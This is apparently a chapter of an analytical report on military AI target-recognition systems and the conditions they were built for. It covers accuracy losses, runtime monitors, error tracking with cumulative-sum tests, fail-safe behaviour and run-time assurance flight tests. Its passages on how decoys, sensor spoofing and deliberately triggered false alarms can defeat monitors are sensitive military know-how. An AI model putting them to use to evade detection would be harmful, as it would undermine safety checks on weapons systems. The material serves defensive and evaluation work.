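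The choice of task can also hide a loss of performance. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available detectors on a new military dataset. It groups tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class so that models trained on civilian pictures can be compared. A detector that scored well on this test would be useful for checking whether a road is empty, but it might still be unable to tell a tank from a bus.

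### Can adaptation recover the loss?

The obvious remedy is to retrain on pictures from the new conditions, but a force may not have them when it needs them, so researchers have tried to make artificial ones. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) turns ordinary colour pictures into infrared ones. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) use generative AI to produce aerial pictures labelled with the vehicles' locations. The team, which includes US Army researchers, also labelled new test pictures from New Zealand and Utah.

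The method scored 4 to 23 per cent higher on AP50 than detectors trained only in the original region. AP50 accounts for both missed vehicles and false alarms, and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half.

An improvement does not by itself show how much of a loss the method recovered. Let B be the score before the change, S the score after it, and R the score after adaptation. The recovered share is

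(R − S) / (B − S)

If a detector's score falls from 85 to 50 and adaptation raises it to 60, the method has recovered 10 of the 35 points lost, or 29 per cent. Hiding most of the background in Shaya's radar images recovered 8 of the 74 points lost, or 11 per cent. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem of new scenes either. In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X, which was pretrained this way, scored 16.8 per cent, below ConvNeXt's 22.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with both models below 20 per cent.

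Benchmarks can change one condition at a time and repeat a measurement exactly, so they are the best evidence of how much a particular change reduces performance. However, they do not include an opponent: nobody tried to hide the 40 vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, and the test pictures stay the same while researchers improve their models. In a war, an enemy could combine an unfamiliar scene with an unfamiliar angle and add camouflage, and performance could fall further than in any of the tests that change one condition.

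### New years and new regions

FMoW-WILDS is an older benchmark that separates test images from training images by year and region. *OT on the Map* (2026) describes it as 523,846 satellite images taken between 2002 and 2018, divided mainly by continent. The task is to classify buildings and land use into 62 classes. The task is civilian, but an intelligence service that analyses satellite images faces the same changes in architecture, vegetation and sensors.

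The benchmark's main contribution is its scoring. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) explains that researchers report overall accuracy, accuracy in the worst region, and the drop in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a model is right 82 per cent of the time in four regions that supply 96 per cent of the pictures, and 32 per cent of the time in a fifth region that supplies the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, but a force that deploys to the fifth region would get 32 per cent.

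A worst-case score can depend on very little data. In a related benchmark of wildlife photographs, some locations have only a handful of pictures, so a single mistake can decide the worst score. *Chaos Is a LADDER* therefore also gives an average over locations with at least 50 pictures.

Broad regions can also hide differences. In its experiments, *OT on the Map* replaced continents with countries or smaller regions, and used only pictures from 2016 and 2017 so that changes over time would not be confused with differences between places. It kept the 25 areas with the most training pictures. That makes statistical sense, but a force may be sent to a country with very few pictures.

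### The US Air Force's missile experiment

The best-known military figure comes from a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the software was accurate "maybe about 25 percent" of the time on the second sensor's data, although it was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

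The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest *Radar Sweep* (2021) repeated Defense One's description of the change as a "subtle tweak". The account doesn't show how much each difference contributed, but the radar benchmarks suggest that the angle alone could have caused much of the drop in performance.

Simpson said the software had performed well under the original conditions, but he gave no score, so the size of the fall is unknown. He also did not say how many cases were tested. His account is good evidence that a military system can fail badly while reporting high confidence, but it cannot be used to estimate how often other systems do so. Simpson blamed the training data and still favoured using AI to detect targets.

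### Project Maven in snow and jungle

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 with software to pick out objects in drone video. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article on reporting by the *New York Times*, repeats accuracy figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow. If snow also hides tanks from people, part of Maven's drop in accuracy may be unrelated to its training.

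Katrina Manson, who has since written a book on the programme, gave more figures in an interview with The Wire China. Developers had trained the early models on desert footage. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Manson is a Bloomberg reporter, so her account may share sources with the 2024 figures and should not count as independent confirmation.

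Developers recovered some of the lost performance in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how US officers collected more satellite pictures in early 2022, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. Scores began to rise, but she gives no final figure. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) writes that by May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. Retraining a model may take a night, but reaching regular use took about three months from the invasion.

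The later results are mixed. Maven's developers trained models to recognise Chinese warships and demonstrated a working one to General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was below what anyone would want, and that on a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could disrupt tracking. She told Bateman that target recognition on board the drones had not been successful.

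### Claims from combat

Combat is the only setting with a real opponent, but it seldom provides independent proof of what was on the ground. Kraus recounts a raid in which Maven's software detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. He also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. A single success like the one in the raid is weak evidence about the error rate.

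Counts of targets have a similar problem. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. Calculating accuracy from this number would require checking what was at each location and searching again for targets the software had missed. Enemy troops holding the ground may prevent these checks, and a strike may destroy the evidence. The early software could not verify its own detections either, because it could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret.

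A member of the Maven team told Manson that the machine "can't be worse than a human". Bloomberg's figures for tanks, if they are right, contradict this. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm, and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. This counts against any claim that AI had already made strikes safer, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the places they hit may also have changed.

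### How an average conceals the loss

If s is the share of a system's cases that fall outside its domain, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy inside + s × accuracy outside

Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time inside its domain and 50 per cent outside. When 5 per cent of cases are outside, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50 = 92.75 per cent. When 40 per cent are outside, its accuracy falls to 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 50 = 77 per cent. The model is the same, but it now makes 23 mistakes per 100 cases instead of about 7. If a force requires an overall accuracy of 90 per cent, the model meets the requirement only when no more than one case in nine is outside the domain.

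The formula also makes the Maven figures harder to interpret. If the 60 per cent was an average that included snow, the loss was larger than it appears, and nobody can calculate it without knowing what share of the pictures showed snow. If a fifth did, for example, accuracy without snow was 67.5 per cent.

A high average is weak evidence about how a model performs outside its domain. Shaya's radar model scored 96.8 per cent in familiar scenes and 22.8 per cent in new ones. If 5 per cent of cases came from new scenes, its overall accuracy would be 93.1 per cent, slightly higher than the 92.75 per cent of a model that scores 95 per cent inside its domain and 50 per cent outside it. If 40 per cent of cases came from new scenes, Shaya's model would score 67.2 per cent and the other model 77 per cent.

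A larger share of cases from outside the domain would expose the difference in performance, but random testing may supply very few of them. If 5 per cent of a 400-case test falls outside the domain, that is only 20 cases, and a score of 50 per cent on them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Testers who want to measure performance outside the domain have to collect those cases deliberately.

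## How can a departure from the domain be detected?

Engineers can detect a departure in three main ways. They can compare measurable attributes such as height and light with set limits, test whether the system's inputs differ statistically from reference data, or track how often its answers are wrong. The first two can raise an alarm within seconds, but they do not show whether the system is making mistakes. Tracking errors does show this, but someone must first find out the right answers, which in a war may take days or never happen.

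### Checking attributes against limits

The simplest runtime monitor checks each attribute on a list against a permitted range. The vehicle-spotting drone might read its height, position, camera angle and the time once a second, and raise an alarm if any value is out of range. The rules are ordinary code, so engineers can verify them in the usual way. But the monitor needs a reliable sensor for every attribute, and someone has to choose the limits.

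Choosing limits is hard when nobody knows where a trained model starts to fail. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn these limits from simulation. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller corrects the steering. The requirement might be that the aircraft is never more than 2.5 m off the centreline for more than ten time steps.

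The engineers first simulate many runs. The simulator varies the hour between 6 am and 6 pm, makes it rain in a third of the runs, and starts the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off course. The engineers keep only the data that the aircraft could measure reliably in service. Torfah and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day but not the camera images, because the network being checked depends on the same camera.

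The engineers then cut each run into short windows and label each window by what happened next. If a pilot needs five seconds to take over, a window counts as unsafe when the aircraft breaks the requirement within the following five seconds. A learning algorithm then finds the combinations of attributes that tend to precede a breach of the requirement, and these become the limits.

Two windows with identical measurements sometimes have opposite labels. Engineers may have to resolve such conflicts before training, but the conflicts are also useful because they suggest that an attribute missing from the list affected the result. For TaxiNet, the missing attribute could be skid marks. The aircraft recovers from a small patch of skid marks, but a long stretch could take it off the runway.

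*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Torfah, 2026) tests a related monitor in simulated driving. The monitor uses the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the distance to other road users to choose among several trained controllers. If none seems safe enough, it switches to a slower fail-safe controller. A run failed if the car left its lane for more than 30 time steps or, in a busier city scenario, if it crashed.

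The team used 15 controllers, each trained for different conditions. Averaging their outputs failed in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90 per cent of the city runs. With the monitor, up to 80 per cent of the steering runs and 70 per cent of the city runs were safe, but only when the team accepted false alarms (unnecessary switches to the fail-safe) at rates of up to 30 per cent. When the team added conditions that no controller had been trained for, all the methods failed in more than half of the runs, although using the fail-safe more often again helped.

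The simulator describes the weather and light with 14 exact settings, but a real vehicle has to estimate them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues in a case study that an automated lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. A separate claim in that argument is that software classifies the conditions correctly, so the paper suggests tracking how often the software misses snowfall once the lorry is in service. An operator could do this by comparing the lorry's records with those of weather stations along the route, although a force has fewer such stations behind enemy lines.

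Flight tests are less common than simulations. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) reports a flight test in which software checked during the flight whether the aircraft stayed within its ODD. It concludes that such checks can support performance as well as safety.

An attribute monitor misses any change that leaves its attributes within their limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The domain required clear daylight, but the available data contained no weather information. The monitor therefore checked only six values for the aircraft's position and orientation, such as whether the roll angle was between −10° and 10°. Fog or a dirty lens would not have triggered it.

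### Comparing inputs with reference data

A monitor can also check whether the images themselves are out of distribution, meaning that they differ substantially from the training data. Dario and colleagues tested a simple detector of such images, based on Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*.

The software measures four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It then fits a curve to the distribution of each property and marks off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent. In use, it measures the same properties of each new image and rejects the image if any of them falls within those extremes. This method requires representative training images but no correct answers or extra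 sensors.

Dario and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks the network's internal values. It stores the last layer's values for correct detections in training, draws boxes around groups of them, and rejects a new detection whose values lie outside every box.

All three monitors were run on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. Without a monitor, the runway software made an error in 20.2 per cent of the images. The percentages in the first two columns were calculated from the published results.

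| Monitor | Images rejected (%) | Share of errors stopped (%) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 20.5 | 23 | 15.9 |
| Input statistics | 19.1 | 20 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 10.6 | 20 | 6.6 |
| All three | 40.8 | 48 | 31.1 |

The first two monitors were hardly better than chance at predicting errors. The attribute monitor rejected 20.5 per cent of the images and stopped 23 per cent of the errors, while rejecting as many images at random would have stopped about 20.5 per cent. Checking internal values stopped about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. With all three monitors in place, the software was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the accepted images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

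This is a harsh test of the first two monitors, because they are meant to detect unusual conditions whether or not the software can handle them. In a second experiment, closer to that purpose, the team added fog, blur and noise to the same images. The position data stayed the same, so the attribute monitor could not detect the change.

| Change to the images | Images with an error (%) | Rejected by input monitor (%) | Rejected by internal monitor (%) |
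|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 10.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 12.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 94.7 | 17.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 100 | 21.0 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 100 | 13.2 |

The input monitor detected heavy fog and noise very well. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the errors, but the monitor rejected about the same share of images as it did for unaltered images. The four properties evidently stayed within their normal ranges. The internal monitor barely reacted to heavy noise, although the software was wrong on more than four in five images. Noise also distorts the internal values that this monitor relies on.

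*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check. Engineers first identify the internal features that the network's estimate depends on. During operation, the monitor discards an estimate if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. This might catch some of the high-confidence errors that the tests above miss.

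*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) holds that monitors must detect shifts in the data as a whole, as well as single images that fall outside the domain. Suppose the vehicle-spotting drone is approved for use in fog, and fog appears in 5 per cent of its reference pictures. Each foggy picture is then within the domain, and the operators would expect about 20 in the next 400. If the pictures are independent, the probability of getting 40 or more by chance is below 1 in 10,000. But 400 pictures from one misty morning amount to little more than a single observation, so it makes sense to compare many flights.

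Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, put the detection of such shifts on the research agenda of the Pentagon's operational test office. But even better statistics cannot reveal concept shift by comparing inputs, because the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change.

### How many alarms are true?

The value of an alarm depends on how often the system is outside its domain as well as on the monitor. If s is the share of cases outside the domain, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f its false-alarm rate in normal cases, then

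share of alarms that are true = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of departures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would do the following:

| Cases outside the domain | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Missed departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 400 (40%) | 360 | 30 | 92% | 40 |

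In the first row, nearly three alarms in four are false, and a crew may learn to ignore them. In the second, the alarms are trustworthy, but about one case in 15 without an alarm is outside the domain, compared with about one in 470 in the first row. A crew that trained with the monitor in familiar conditions could therefore become too suspicious of alarms and too confident when there are none.

Frequent checks make the problem worse. At one check per second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces 180 false alarms an hour. The developers could require three alarms in a row. If the checks were independent, this would reduce the false alarms to about one every two hours, and the monitor would still detect a departure in 73 per cent of sets of three checks. But consecutive pictures are very similar, so the real improvement would be smaller, because whatever caused one false alarm will often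 cause the next two.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports a monitor that performed better, although only in simulation. The monitor combines 44 rules about the phases of a drone's flight with five statistical models that vote on whether the flight is abnormal. It detected an average of 93.84 per cent of anomalies across six types of fault, with 2.33 per cent false positives. For heavy wind and sensor faults, it detected more than 99 per cent. If 2 per cent of cases were abnormal, only about 45 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

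People rated their understanding of the anomalies at 6.6 out of 7 when they had the monitor's explanations, compared with 3.2 when they had only the raw data. Clear explanations do not reduce the number of false alarms, but they may help a crew dismiss them faster. The anomalies were faults in the flight itself, such as engine failures, which are probably easier to recognise than an unfamiliar camouflage net.

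### Tracking errors against confirmed outcomes

A rise in mistakes is the most direct evidence that a system has left the conditions it can handle. Analysts can track this with a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score of confirmed results. They set two accuracy figures in advance, the normal one and a lower one that they want to detect.

Suppose the vehicle-spotting drone's reports are normally right 95 per cent of the time, and the analysts want to know if this falls to 80 per cent. An error is four times as likely after the fall (20 per cent compared with 5), so each error adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the score. A correct report is slightly less likely after the fall, so it adds ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.172. The score after report n is

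Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

where ℓₙ is 1.386 for an error and −0.172 for a correct report. The score cannot fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of good results would build up credit and delay the alarm when performance worsened.

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.908, at least 1,000 confirmed reports will pass on average before a false alarm, provided that accuracy stays at 95 per cent and the results are independent. Five errors in a row are enough to reach it. After a fall to 80 per cent, the score rises on average by

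0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 ≈ 0.140

per report, so the alarm takes roughly 6.908 / 0.140 ≈ 49 confirmed reports. A lower threshold of ln 100 would reduce this to about 33, but false alarms could then come as often as every 100 reports.

Smaller falls take much longer to detect. The next table assumes that the analysts tune the test to each fall and keep the threshold at ln 1000.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Confirmed reports needed, roughly |
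|---|---|
| 90% | 330 |
| 80% | 49 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 50% | 8 |

If analysts can confirm ten reports a day, a fall in accuracy to 80 per cent takes about five days to detect. If the drone makes 200 reports a day, it will have produced nearly 1,000 by then, including about 150 more wrong ones than usual.

The same kind of test works on sensor signals that arrive continuously, but only if the signal separates normal from abnormal cases. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compares ways of detecting small chips in the blades of a six-rotor drone. When set to detect 80 per cent of the damage, a cumulative-sum test had a false-alarm rate of 55.1 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the paper's own method, which borrows from particle physics. At 95 per cent detection, the rates rose to 85.0 and 69.4 per cent.

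The paper also reports that its method detected 93.0 per cent of cases of 10 per cent blade damage with 5 per cent false alarms. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, which imply a detection rate below 80 per cent at that false-alarm rate, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the method is tested. All the methods did well on a different drone with chipped, bent or cut propellers, which vibrate more strongly.

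### When nobody knows the right answer

In defence, confirmed outcomes are often few, late and selective. A surveillance drone may report hundreds of vehicles that nobody visits, and those that move away leave nothing to check. Strikes receive more attention but can destroy the evidence. If confirmation takes a week, the cumulative-sum test starts a week late, however well analysts set its threshold.

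Checking only some reports can completely hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose half of the drone's reports carry high confidence and half low. Under new conditions, the high-confidence reports stay 95 per cent accurate while the low-confidence ones fall to 65 per cent, which brings overall accuracy to 80 per cent. But commanders tend to act on the high-confidence reports, so analysts later check those. Accuracy among the checked reports remains 95 per cent, and the test does not raise an alarm.

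Missed vehicles are an even bigger gap. If a drone overlooks every vehicle under a new kind of net, the reports it does make may still all be correct. To find such failures, someone has to search places where the drone reported nothing.

The checks themselves may also be wrong, especially if the analysts use the drone's own video. Suppose they overlook half of the drone's mistakes. After the fall to 80 per cent accuracy, they would record errors in only 10 per cent of reports. In the test described above, the average change in the score would then be

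0.10 × 1.386 − 0.90 × 0.172 ≈ −0.016

The score would tend to fall, and an alarm would come only through an unlucky run of recorded errors.

A force can reduce these problems without confirming every report if analysts check a random sample that includes reports nobody acted on. For example, they can check all the high-confidence reports and a random tenth of the others. Counting each checked report from the second group ten times then gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, though a less precise one than checking every report would give.

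Friendly vehicles with position trackers offer another way to check the drone's results. Each time the drone flies over one, its operators learn whether it found and identified the vehicle correctly. This check is cheap and quick, and it also shows which vehicles the drone missed. But friendly vehicles may differ from enemy vehicles in type and camouflage, so good results on them do not rule out failure on enemy vehicles.

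### Deception that looks normal

An opponent's decoy may fool a monitor even if it was not designed to. A truck 1 km away, about 33 pixels long, fills at most 0.01 per cent of a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Replacing it with a decoy would hardly change the brightness, saturation, entropy or edges of the whole picture, so the input monitor used for the runway images would accept the picture. Even if the monitor measured a small patch around each detection, a good decoy would still resemble the real vehicle.

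Internal monitors have a similar weakness. A decoy works because it gives the network the features of a tank, and the monitor raises an alarm when those features are missing. Attackers can also change inputs in ways that people do not notice. The US Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason it is hard to generalise from tests of AI.

Attribute monitors depend on sensors, which an opponent can deceive. If spoofing makes a drone's satellite position appear to be inside its permitted area when the drone is outside it, a position check will not detect the departure. The drone can compare the satellite position with one calculated from its own motion sensors. If that calculation can be off by up to 100 m after 5 km of flight, the comparison would reveal an error of 500 m but not one of 80 m.

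Independent sensors are the best general way to detect departures, but how a force combines them affects both how many departures they detect and how many alarms are false. Suppose that 2 per cent of cases are outside the domain, and that two monitors each detect 90 per cent of these departures and raise false alarms in 5 per cent of normal cases. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. If either monitor can raise the alarm, together they detect 99 per cent of departures, but they raise false alarms in 9.75 per cent of normal cases, and only 17 per cent of alarms are true. If both must agree, 87 per cent of alarms are true, but they detect only 81 per cent of departures.

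Two monitors that use the same camera will make many of the same mistakes, so adding the second improves detection less than these figures suggest. A monitor that uses a thermal camera is more independent of one that uses a daylight camera, since it could detect that a decoy has no warm engine. The opponent could respond by putting a heater in the decoy, but that would at least make each decoy more expensive.

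An opponent can also exploit a sensitive monitor. If smoke reliably triggers an alarm and the drone then stops reporting, a few smoke generators could protect a convoy even if the classifier could still recognise the vehicles. Developers should therefore test how easily an opponent can cause false alarms, as well as how often they happen by chance.

### Limited computing and lost links

A small drone has to run its monitors on the same computer as its recognition software. The image properties that Dario and colleagues used take little computation, and they chose boxes for the internal monitor partly because boxes are fast. Comparing the answers of several networks takes much more computation. If one network takes 40 milliseconds per picture and a new picture arrives every 100 milliseconds, five networks running in turn would take 200 milliseconds and fall behind.

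The drone could run the computationally demanding check on every tenth picture if a one-second delay is acceptable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also recommends monitoring the model's delay, along with the sensors, surroundings, data flow and answers. A correct answer that arrives late may give a position that the vehicle has already left.

Monitoring that depends on people or computers on the ground stops when the link is lost. This tends to happen when monitoring is especially needed, because an enemy who is jamming the link may also be using decoys. The essential checks therefore have to run on board, with their reference data loaded before take-off. For the vehicle-spotting drone, these checks would cover the limits on height, position, light and image quality.

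Analysts can catch some of what the onboard monitors miss by reviewing each mission afterwards. The drone can store every picture that triggered an alarm and a random sample of the rest, which analysts can compare with other drones' pictures, satellite images or reports from troops. If they could check 50 of the drone's reports, chosen at random, from each flight, they would typically detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent after about one flight. The review comes too late to help that flight, but it can give grounds for stopping the next one.

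When a drone doesn't return, its recordings are lost, and the enemy is most likely to shoot drones down where its defences are strongest. The remaining recordings will therefore contain too few examples of the most dangerous conditions. Having drones send a few compressed pictures and the monitor's readings whenever the link works would preserve some evidence from the lost flights.

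## What should a system do outside its domain?

A system outside its domain should take the least risky action that its working functions allow, which is not always to stop. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops or moves to a harmless state when something goes wrong, and fail-operational if it keeps performing its essential functions. Developers have to choose between these before a mission because a drone that loses its link, for example, can't receive new instructions.

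### Stopping or continuing

A lorry that meets unexpected snow can usually pull over and wait. Stopping isn't always safe even on roads, and the University of York's guidance gives the example of a flash flood, which could sweep away a stationary car. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can repeat, such as a circle. Circling uses fuel, and over enemy territory it gives air-defence crews more time to aim. An air-defence battery can shut down easily, but this doesn't stop the incoming missiles.

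Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) discuss this difference in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper on moving civilian research into defence. They accept that halting suits many civilian systems, but in defence they often prefer reduced operation because inaction can itself cause a mission to fail. They add that crewed aircraft in particular may have to be fail-operational, since losing a function in flight could be catastrophic. The paper comes from fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers to build demonstrators of such technology. It makes a good case that forces need graceful degradation, but it includes no tests of how safely a system can degrade.

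The right reduced form depends on what has gone wrong. For the vehicle-spotting drone, the developers might choose these:

| Problem | What still works | Reduced behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fog hides the ground | Flight, navigation, link | Stop reporting vehicles, keep recording, fly out of the fog |
| No radio link | Recognition, navigation | Follow the stored route and save reports for later |
| No satellite navigation | Recognition, link, motion sensors | Stay further from the boundary as position error grows, and return early |
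| Intelligence reports a new decoy | Flight, navigation, link | Send pictures without labels for an analyst to judge |

The University of York calls such a plan a minimum risk strategy. The simplest is to return to the domain, as a submersible does when it has sunk too deep and rises again. A system can't do this if the whole region has bad weather. A standard response can also be wrong in an unusual place. If a storm blows a drone out to sea and it loses contact with its base, landing may destroy it. Spacecraft engineers avoid such problems by protecting a few basic functions. In safe mode, a satellite turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

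### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets a controller that nobody has fully verified operate a vehicle, while simpler software stops it from breaking set limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller that needed supervision was a person, but the same method works for a neural network:

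1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the vehicle would be if it followed that command for one short step.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the proposed command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

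command used = proposed command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; backup command, otherwise

The safe set is smaller than the set of permitted positions. A car heading for a wall at 100 mph from two feet away has not hit it yet, but no brakes could stop the car in time. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup manoeuvre can still succeed.

Suppose the vehicle-spotting drone flies at 20 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and its backup controller turns away at a bank angle of 30°. The radius of the turn is

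v² / (g tan φ) = 20² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 71 m

so the turn must begin at least 71 m before the edge. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would push the drone further during the turn and raise the distance to about 135 m. If jamming also left the drone's position uncertain by 100 m, it would need 235 m. The safety of the turn thus depends on the monitor's own assumptions about wind and position.

The main advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switching rule, and need not repeat this work when someone retrains the network. That would help a force that retrains models overnight. But runtime assurance covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. A drone with a retrained network could stay inside its geofence and still misidentify every lorry, so the network still needs regression testing. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance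 adds components that can fail or be attacked, and that it does not fully remove the need for confidence in the primary controller.

### Tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tested these ideas on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The system blended the two controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly:

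command used = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180° turn. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and descend below 18,700 feet, and the system prevented both. It also kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace when the pilot rolled towards it.

The mathematical guarantee applies to the simplified model that Singletary and colleagues used, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed, so the load factor briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. A small safety margin could have kept the load factor within its limit, but a margin chosen for calm air might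 be too small in a storm.

AI has also flown the X-62A, including in dogfights against crewed F-16s in September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots on board never had to take control in 21 earlier missions. Even if those missions were independent and typical, we can be 95 per cent confident only that pilots would have to take control in fewer than about 13 per cent of missions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots did not need to disengage the AI during the dogfights either.

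A safety pilot told The Air Current that the team had kept the aircraft's automatic "safety trips", and that each test carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. That low risk is therefore evidence that the AI, automatic protection and pilot were safe together, and much weaker evidence that the AI was safe alone. The first simulations did not include rules against overloading the airframe, which the developers added before live flights. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency behind the programme, also found some differences between simulated and live results.

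There is less published evidence of runtime assurance correcting an AI pilot in flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested it on a neural network controller, but in a simulation of the X-62A. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, but it gives no results for the rules. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI using an infrared sensor intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. This shows that the AI could do the task, but not how well a monitor would have stopped a dangerous command.

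A good network may rarely approach a limit, so ordinary flights may seldom test the monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test that addresses this by also using a scripted primary controller, which engineers can program to approach the limit as often as they need.

### Why target identification is harder

Runtime assurance suits flight limits because an altimeter can measure height, physics can predict the aircraft's position a few seconds ahead, and a level turn is usually safe whatever the primary controller was doing. Target identification has no equivalents to these. No instrument on the vehicle-spotting drone directly measures whether a vehicle is a tank. A simple, verified program that could check the classifier's answers would itself have to recognise tanks, so developers who had one would have little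 need for the classifier.

The only simple fallback for a system outside its domain is to give no answer. This is safe enough for a drone that counts lorries, but an air-defence battery that withholds fire may let a missile through. If it instead fires at every uncertain target, it may kill friendly aircrew, as Patriot units did in 2003. Neither choice can be called safe until the approaching object is identified.

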